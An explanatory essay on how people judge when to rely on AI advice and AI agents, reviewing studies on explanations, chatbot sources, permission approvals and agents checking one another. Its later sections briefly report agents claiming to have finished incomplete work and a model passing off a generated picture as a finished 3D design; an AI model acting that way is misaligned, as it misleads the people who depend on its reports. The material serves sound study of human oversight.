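If Hana makes a sensible bet and loses, it seems unfair to call her reliance inappropriate. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this objection to the usual definition, which judges reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right and which the paper calls outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications. The AI recommends approving both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. On the outcome-graded definition, the banker was right to follow the advice for one loan and wrong for the other, although she had no way to tell the applications apart.

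Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which treats following the AI as appropriate when a person can expect it to do better than they would, whatever the outcome. If someone is right 60 percent of the time and the AI is right 99.999 percent of the time, they should follow the AI when unsure, including on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

This is the better standard for judging a single decision, and it also sets a fairer target for the two scores. A doctor who followed the AI for every adult and her own judgment for every child would have a relative AI reliance of 20/24, or 0.83, and a relative self-reliance of 10/14, or 0.71. Nobody who knew only whether a patient was an adult or a child would do better, so it would be wrong to mark her down for not scoring 1 on both.

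But the standard depends on what information people should have used, because they can defend almost any reliance as a good bet if they count only the information they happened to look at. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made a good bet if we count only the GPS receiver's record, but given the stakes, a reasonable strategy included a quick comparison with Loran-C, the ship's other navigation system.

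Hana could defend her second batch in the same way. The AI is right more often than she is, so if she cannot tell when it is wrong, she should follow it every time. The first batch weakens this defense because it shows that she could often tell when the AI was wrong.

Fok and Weld suggest that researchers who don't want to grade strategies should drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure how well the person and the AI perform together. Some studies already do this, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. But joint performance would be a poor early warning, because Hana's rose from 40 to 41 while her independent judgment nearly disappeared.

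### Advice without a right answer

All of these measures were designed for questions with a right answer and advice that people either accept or reject. When the advice is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the initial gap. If someone values a house at $200,000, sees an AI's estimate of $240,000 and settles on $230,000, the weight is 30,000/40,000, or 0.75. Like the agreement rate, this measures how much the advice influenced the person but not whether it should have.

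Much of what people ask chatbots for is harder to score. A draft letter may be partly good, so people may keep some sentences and rewrite others. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Suppose a man is inclined to move in with his sick father, and a chatbot advises him to do it because the house will gain value. A month later, the advice has changed his reasons, and he is thinking mostly about the house. Both of Schemmer and colleagues' scores would leave him out, because his first answer matched the chatbot's.

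## Do explanations help people know when to rely on an AI?

Hana, the emergency doctor, followed her AI about as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases. Designers of explainable AI hope to fix this. If the AI showed her what led it to report a break, she might notice when the basis was bad, or she might just find the AI more convincing.

### What Hoffman and colleagues want from explanations

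Hoffman and colleagues want users of explainable AI to learn whether, when and why to trust or mistrust it. In *Measures for explainable AI*, they expect users to learn this from experience, especially with hard cases at the limits of what the AI can do well. Hana would learn little from another obvious break in an adult's arm, because she and the AI would both get it right. She could learn more from a child's wrist, because children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage that look like dark lines on an X-ray, and an AI that mistakes one for a break will probably make the same mistake again.

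Hoffman and colleagues also regard explaining as an interaction, so whether a statement explains anything depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. They list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, such as how to avoid the system's failures and what it would have done in a different case. Most experiments address only one of these, how the system reached the decision it just made. Researchers call the answer a local explanation. In the talk slides *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, Hoffman (2019) criticized the field's focus on local explanations and wrote that explainable AI must help users identify "boundary conditions".

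Many researchers have had the simpler aim of making people trust AI more. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, tested the common assumption that explanations increase trust, which it notes earlier research had not always supported. But more trust is not necessarily better. An explanation that made Hana trust the AI more on every X-ray would help her with adults' X-rays and hurt her with children's. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis and colleagues (2020) argue that the focus on trust has misled researchers, and that they should measure whether explanations are useful. Hoffman's own slides list "Instills Trust" among the qualities by which users judge an explanation, so he has not entirely avoided the simpler aim either.

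### From explanation to performance

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize a chain of effects. Instruction gives users a first mental model, meaning their understanding of the AI, the task and the situation. Experience and good explanations improve this model, and a better model leads to better performance and appropriate reliance. The team later called the chain "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological model. Researchers have tested some of its links more thoroughly than others.

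The chain begins with good explanations that satisfy users. To test their satisfaction questionnaire, Hoffman's team had eight students and junior researchers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, fell just short of statistical significance. None of these explanations came from an AI describing its own output. The team warns that people can feel satisfied even when their understanding is flawed.

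Explanations are supposed to improve people's mental model of the AI. The studies in which people predicted and explained the moves of game-playing agents support this, at least when people have to reflect on what they see. But an explanation can give people a false idea of the machine. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. However, a language model can produce a good argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

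The evidence that better mental models improve performance is mixed. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly. *Metrics for Explainable AI* proposed as a "primary hypothesis" that performance also measures the quality of a mental model, but by 2023 the team called this an assumption that needed testing.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment with an assistant that people could question about an AI's advice, offers some support. People who scored higher on an objective test of their understanding performed better with the AI, but those who found the explanations useful or trusted the AI more did not. This second group accepted good advice more often but also rejected bad advice less often, and the two effects canceled out. These are correlations, so the people who understood more may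 have been better at the task to begin with.

The team's most distinctive hypothesis is that people will rely on an AI appropriately if they have explored its competence envelope and seen how, when and why it fails. *Measures for explainable AI* reports no experiment that tests it. Most of the experiments that follow test whether local explanations change people's decisions, without examining people's mental models of the AI.

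### Explaining right and wrong advice

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the people. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Even a bad explanation would have raised people's scores if it made them agree with that AI more often.

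Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the admission questions, it was a short argument prepared by one of the researchers. Each group had about 100 people. Those judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90 percent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

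On the beer reviews, people got 82 percent right on their own, 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlighted words. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

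The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw highlighted words did about 5 percent better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried a version that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. As they had hoped, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But people still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

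### Thinking before seeing the advice

Explanations may persuade people partly because people do not think about them. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think first. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements, showing how many carbohydrates each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong one.

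Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well the 199 people in the analysis identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI's explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
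| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist bad advice, though when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall results barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent on the meals where the AI was right, which nearly canceled the larger gain on the rest. Forcing would have helped more if the AI had made more mistakes, and could have done harm if it had made fewer.

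People's ratings were a poor indicator of what helped them. Those who said they trusted the AI more, or would like to use it often, did worse when the AI was wrong.

### Making answers cheaper to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people choose to overrely on AI, not always consciously, by weighing the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation could change that choice by making answers quicker to check. When the AI was wrong only 1 percent of the time, Hana's check was not worth making because it took two minutes and saved 36 seconds on average. It would be worth making if the AI marked the break clearly enough for her to check it in 12 seconds.

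The researchers tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following it.

In this first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted routes made no clear difference on small mazes (10 squares on a side) or medium ones (25 squares). A small maze is so easy to solve that a highlighted route saves little effort. On large mazes (50 squares), people with highlighted routes accepted wrong answers less often and got more mazes right.

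Another 170 people received the route in words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it onto the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Each wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a line drawn through a wall, that people could recognize without special knowledge. When an AI misreads an X-ray, its explanation may not contain such an obvious mistake.

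### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the experiments with reviews and admission questions, offer a general account of these results. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is correct. They compare mazes to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

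Their examples use the same kind of explanation with different results. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, so the user can read that sentence and be sure. In the second, an AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It wrongly says yes and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but the user has to read the whole review to find that out.

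An explanation of the second kind can mislead people into accepting a wrong answer because the AI's reason sounds plausible, as it does about the film, or into rejecting a right answer because the reason is bad. Even someone who avoids both mistakes has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

Verification can make even a bad AI useful. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person is right 80 percent of the time and an AI only 10 percent, but the AI's explanations always show whether it is right. The person accepts its answer in those 10 percent of cases and solves the rest alone:

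0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.82

Together they are right 82 percent of the time, which is better than either could do alone.

Some explanations let people verify only part of an AI's answer. If the AI's route goes through a wall, people can see that the route is bad, but there may still be another way to the exit. Even when the route is valid, another exit may be closer. Fok and Weld suggest that the AI would have to show the shortest route to each exit to rule this out.

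Fok and Weld checked their argument against 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, including the mazes, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three, including Bansal's tasks, it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence. The pattern is impressive, but five tasks are not many. Fok and Weld also decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which makes it easier for a theory to fit.

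The meal experiment fits less well. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognized, so people could compare the list with the photograph and see what was missing. About half of the people without an AI picked the right ingredient on those meals, but only 8 percent of those who saw the AI's explanation immediately did. Being able to check an answer evidently helps people little if they do not check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort and benefit helps explain this result because it covers whether people will bother to check as well as whether they can.

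People can also choose well without verification if they know where a system tends to fail. Fok and Weld themselves mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. These photographers don't have to verify the camera's choice each time. Hana could likewise overrule the AI on children's X-rays without examining its reasons.

Hoffman wants explanations to provide this kind of knowledge, and that goal changes which explanations are good. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. A correct proof is useful even if the AI guessed the answer first and found the proof later. But they agree that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time. An unfaithful explanation could help Hana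 check today's X-ray without helping her judge when to rely on the AI for later ones.

### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and many also link to sources. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested both features with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. Each of its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants never learned whether their own answers or Theta's were correct. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

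| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | +5.2 points | +3.0 points |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the questions had surprising answers. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

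The feature that makes people most selective about relying on an AI may not make them most accurate. With Theta right half the time, people averaged 52.6 percent correct with sources and 47.7 percent with explanations. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time, they would get 72 percent right with explanations and 69 percent with sources, because persuading people helps when the advice is usually good. Explanations would overtake sources once the chatbot was right more than about 75 percent of the time. A company that tested only average accuracy might therefore choose the feature that left its users worse at catching mistakes.

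Sources seem to help mainly when people read them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one still got only 37.0 percent of the answers right, compared with 24.2 percent for those who opened none. People chose whether to look, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Theta's sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated ones, and lose that trust when they check the references. It also cites a global survey in which 66 percent of employees relied on language models' output without verifying it. For people who don't check, a source may just be another form of persuasion.

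People can also become less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contains a mistake. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

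The explanations in the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not help people override wrong advice either.

### Are ten cases enough?

*Measures for explainable AI* mentions an "interesting suggestion" that people need fewer than ten cases to develop a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI system. If so, designers could teach people about an AI quickly.

The paper gives no data or reference for the claim. The sentence before it cites Schraagen and colleagues (2020) as an example of outside researchers who had adopted some of the team's measures. The claim may come from that work, from the teams in DARPA's explainable AI program, or both. The paper does not specify which AI systems were involved, how anyone judged that a mental model was "reasonable", or whether people then relied on the AI in the right cases.

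The claim is partly plausible. In the Beta model of trust, the first few successes and failures change trust the most, and people in the chatbot experiments trusted their adviser from the first conversation. But people need much more evidence to learn when to trust an AI than to start trusting it.

Suppose an AI fails in a fraction q of cases, independently of one another. The chance that a user sees no failure in n cases is:

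(1 − q)ⁿ

If the AI fails once in 100 cases, someone who sees nine cases has a 91 percent chance of seeing no failures. They would need to see 299 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Nine successes in a row are not even strong evidence that failures are rare, since an AI that failed a quarter of the time would produce such a run about 7 or 8 percent of the time.

The problem is worse when failures occur only in certain conditions. Maria, the pharmacist, saw her system get 40 out of 40 adult drug combinations right, but she couldn't tell from that how it handled a baby's weight in pounds. And people who never learn the right answers may see a failure without recognizing it, as in the chatbot experiments without feedback.

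Ten cases could teach much more if a designer chose them well. Hana could see five pairs of X-rays instead of ten random ones, with each pair showing an adult's bone that the AI reads correctly and a similar child's bone that it misreads. This would be close to what Hoffman recommends, but the designer would already have to know where the AI fails.

Training of this kind has had some success. The World Economic Forum's *Can you trust your AI assistant?* (2022) describes a method from MIT for teaching people when an AI's predictions are right or wrong. Almost half of the people trained came to understand the AI's abilities accurately.

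### Which explanations make people more selective?

The best evidence favors explanations that make a wrong answer easy to catch, such as a route drawn on a large maze or a link to a reliable source, provided people read it. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI, or adding a fluent argument, mostly persuades people to accept the AI's answer unless they can already recognize its mistakes. In Bansal's experiments, telling people how confident the AI was helped them as much as these explanations did.

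Explanations of where an AI fails are promising but much less tested. They could help most with answers that nobody can verify in time, such as forecasts and some diagnoses. In those cases, Hana would have to decide from what she knows about the AI and the patient, and a convincing reason for the AI's answer could easily make her decision worse.

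## What does appropriate reliance require when an AI agent does the work?

Hana, the emergency doctor, only had to decide whether to accept the AI's answer about each X-ray. People who use AI agents have more to decide, because an agent may take dozens of actions between the request and the result.

Grace manages a touring theater company and has an AI agent book the actors' travel. For each trip, the agent searches for trains and flights, fills in the forms, pays with the company's card and emails the tickets. Grace chooses which trips to delegate, and books the ones that need visas herself. She also chooses which actions the agent must ask about first, whether to watch it work so that she can interrupt, and how closely to check the finished bookings. She can make some of these choices well and others badly. If she reads every payment request but never compares the tickets with the tour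 schedule, she will catch a fare that is too high but overlook a train booked for the wrong day.

The scores for appropriate reliance on advice don't fit this kind of work, because Grace never makes a booking of her own to compare with the agent's. Researchers have mostly counted how often people approve, interrupt and review agents' actions, or asked people about it.

Developers make some of these choices for the user. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of its capability. A developer could require an agent to ask before every payment, even if it can book whole tours flawlessly.

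### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI models, including many with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run on full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

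Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight. In its view, they have stopped approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures.

One possibility is that the experienced users differed from the others from the start. The charts cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. These users may always have been keen on automation, and those who disliked the agent may have left.

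The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret. A person who approves actions by hand can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way left to stop it. If a user gets five requests per turn and refuses 3 percent of them, she will stop the agent in about 14 percent of turns without interrupting it. If she then switches to automatic approval and interrupts in 9 percent of turns, she is stepping in less often than before, even though she interrupts more.

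Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent because they already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent also influences when the user gets involved. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A user who has turned off approvals therefore relies on the agent to ask when it should. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. The company also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Software is also unusually easy to test, as Anthropic notes, whereas Grace can't test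 a train ticket by running it.

These figures describe an older version of the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company replaced user approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on several plans. Letting the agent act without asking is now a weaker sign of trust, because users may simply never have changed the setting.

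### More trust, more selective trust, or habit?

If people's trust had grown evenly, they would review every kind of action less. If they had become more selective, they would stop reading harmless requests but still study dangerous ones. If they were acting out of habit, they would approve dangerous requests that they would have refused after reading them. Anthropic's February figures do not separate approvals of dangerous requests from approvals of harmless ones, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

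Developers say they check some of an agent's permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent at requests they did not expect. One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the computer's C drive. But 33.6 percent of those surveyed about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue.

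People who carefully review one part of an agent's work often don't review the rest as closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code.

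Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

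The same survey offers a test of Hoffman's claim that trust varies with the task. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1 percent. Trust could still vary with the task, because the remaining 70.3 percent includes differences in how each developer treats each activity. If one developer gives agents autonomy in testing but not in planning, and another does the reverse, the two activities have the same average rating even though each developer treats them very differently.

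The most direct evidence of habit comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Although fifty harmless requests are a reason to expect another, they don't justify approving a dangerous command shown on the screen. The testers were not working on their own projects, though, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify moving away from manual approval.

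In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone proves little, since a careful user would also approve 97 percent if that many requests were fine. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not agree to everything. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single command, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for changes.

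People who don't work in software also approve many unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed each action separately allowed about 40 percent of those seven.

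Another group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They let through about 60 percent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. This group saw fewer requests than the first (10.9 on average, compared with 18), so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Some may have liked the extra actions, and nobody in the group risked their own money or files.

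Closer attention would not always be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative requests in 31, so a few involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Attackers may also try to wear reviewers down with requests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks.

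The most likely interpretation is that people are selective about what they delegate and which plans they accept, but often respond out of habit to a stream of individual requests. To confirm this, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and record which approved actions turned out to be harmful.

### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose Grace's agent books 300 similar trips and she finds no mistakes. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, q, is the value at which the chance of such a record, (1 − q)³⁰⁰, falls to 5 percent:

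q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The agent could therefore still be failing about once in 100 bookings. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so Grace would need about 3,000 clean bookings to lower it to 1 in 1,000.

The true failure rate is probably below one in 100, the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, but it is unlikely to be zero. If Grace initially thought every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in her next 300 bookings would be 300/601, or about half.

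Even the 1 percent bound depends on four assumptions: that the bookings are all of the same kind, that they succeed or fail independently, that the system stays the same, and that Grace notices every failure. The table shows what happens to the bound when one of them is false.

| What is different | Example | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 similar, independent bookings | 1.0% |
| The tasks vary | Only 20 of the 300 were flights abroad | 13.9% for flights abroad |
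| Tasks fail together | 30 batches of 10, each all right or all wrong | 9.5% |
| The system changed | A new model took over after booking 260 | 7.2% for the new model |
| Failures go unnoticed | Grace notices one failure in five | 5.0% |

All four assumptions are less likely to hold for agents. The tasks rarely stay the same, because people who have had good results tend to hand over more ambitious work. Longer jobs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step job succeeds 95 percent of the time and a 500-step job only 61 percent.

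The length of a job can be a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how agents performed on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects such as animations and floor plans. The projects that had taken human professionals longest were no harder for the agents than the rest. So Grace can't assume that an agent will manage a short job just because it has managed long ones.

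An agent's failures are seldom independent, because it often reuses the same notes, files and instructions. If it has saved an actor's name misspelled, every ticket it books for him will have the wrong name. The system also changes when a company replaces the model or an airline redesigns its website.

Unnoticed failures may be the most serious problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 percent of developers often found agents claiming to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and developers could report only the failures they noticed. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have considered the project a success.

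The failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. One wrong booking in 100 matters little if Grace can cancel it for free the next day, but a lot if the tickets are nonrefundable and the cast misses opening night. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should have clear limits, show what they are doing, or be able to undo it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its developer platform appear to be irreversible. It makes sense for Grace to save most of her attention for irreversible actions.

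### How quickly does experience go out of date?

The officers on the *Royal Majesty* had used the same GPS receiver for three and a half years, but people who use AI agents may have the same model for less than six months.

When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, human judges found the best agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 2.5 percent of projects. By the time the Center for AI Safety tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the top score was 15.8 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for that model and 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Part of such a gain can come from the test setup, such as how much computing the agent may use on each project.

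Suppose a design studio has learned from long experience which projects Fable 5.1 can complete to a professional standard. Out of 100 projects like those in the index, Fable 5.1 would complete about 18 and Fable 5.2 about 41. If the studio switched to Fable 5.2, its expectations would be wrong for at least 23 of the projects, and for more if the new model failed at some that the old one could do. The studio would be wrong to keep refusing to delegate the projects that only the new model can complete, but also to stop checking the work, since the new model would still fall short on about 59 of the 100.

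People who gave up on an older model may never find out that its successor is better, like the operator who had switched off her controller before engineers repaired it. Those who stay can also have their experience interrupted. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch and later restored it, so anyone who switched to another model in the meantime had a record that mixed two systems.

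A single name can also cover more than one system. Fable 5.2's safeguards flag many questions about cybersecurity or biology as risky, and these go automatically to older, less capable models. A biologist may get excellent help with statistics from Fable 5.2 and then an answer about cells from Opus 5, so the help with statistics is poor evidence of how good the answer about cells is.

### When a language model decides whom to trust

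Some agents delegate work themselves. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. If Grace's agent hands the hotel bookings to another agent, her agent has to decide how closely to check the bookings, and she depends on its judgment.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied this kind of decision with a survival game. Four agents each know the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes if one of them submits the complete password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, but if no agent submits a password, it eliminates one at random. Three of the agents ran on the model being studied, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong. Chen compared how often each model checked its teammates when it had memory of earlier games and when it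 did not.

When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models learned to check much less. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. It did worst in every version of the game in which the teammate sometimes failed, and 99 percent of its deaths came from the penalty for not submitting a password. Chen built that penalty into the game, so the result does not show that constant checking is always harmful. Reduced checking is a measure of reliance. Chen calls it "trust" but makes no claim about what the models believe.

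The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After the teammate failed twice in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its checks at that teammate. After two failures far apart, it aimed only 24 percent, even though one of them was more recent. The Beta model of trust, which only counts successes and failures, would predict no lasting difference. Chen suggests that consecutive failures make a stronger story that the teammate is unreliable. They also give reason to suspect that something has broken.

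In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 invented work scenarios in which the best decision can be calculated. Each scenario had three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 percent of scenarios, and the weakest did so in 56.5 percent.

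Most of the models bought unnecessary tests. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test of a partner that cost 0.30 units and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046. Of 108 unnecessary tests in one group of scenarios, 61 had no value because no result could have led to a better decision.

Some models were also poor at learning from the work itself. In one scenario, an agent plans a route with help from two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes has a slightly lower initial cost than relying on one adviser (1.837 units compared with 1.860), but if one of the routes works, the agent doesn't learn which. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later decisions and lowers the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower initial cost in 14 of 15 such scenarios, yet it bought the same kind of information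 in all seven matching cases that offered it as a separate audit. Frequent checking is therefore a poor sign that a model or a person is finding out what a partner can do.

These scenarios gave the models the costs and the rules that governed their partners' behavior. Agents at work usually have to estimate both, but better estimates may not be enough to fix the problem. When Chu and Huang gave GPT-6 Luna the exact probability that each partner was reliable, it corrected four of its six mistakes but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right.

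### Why should tests and audits count for more than impressions?

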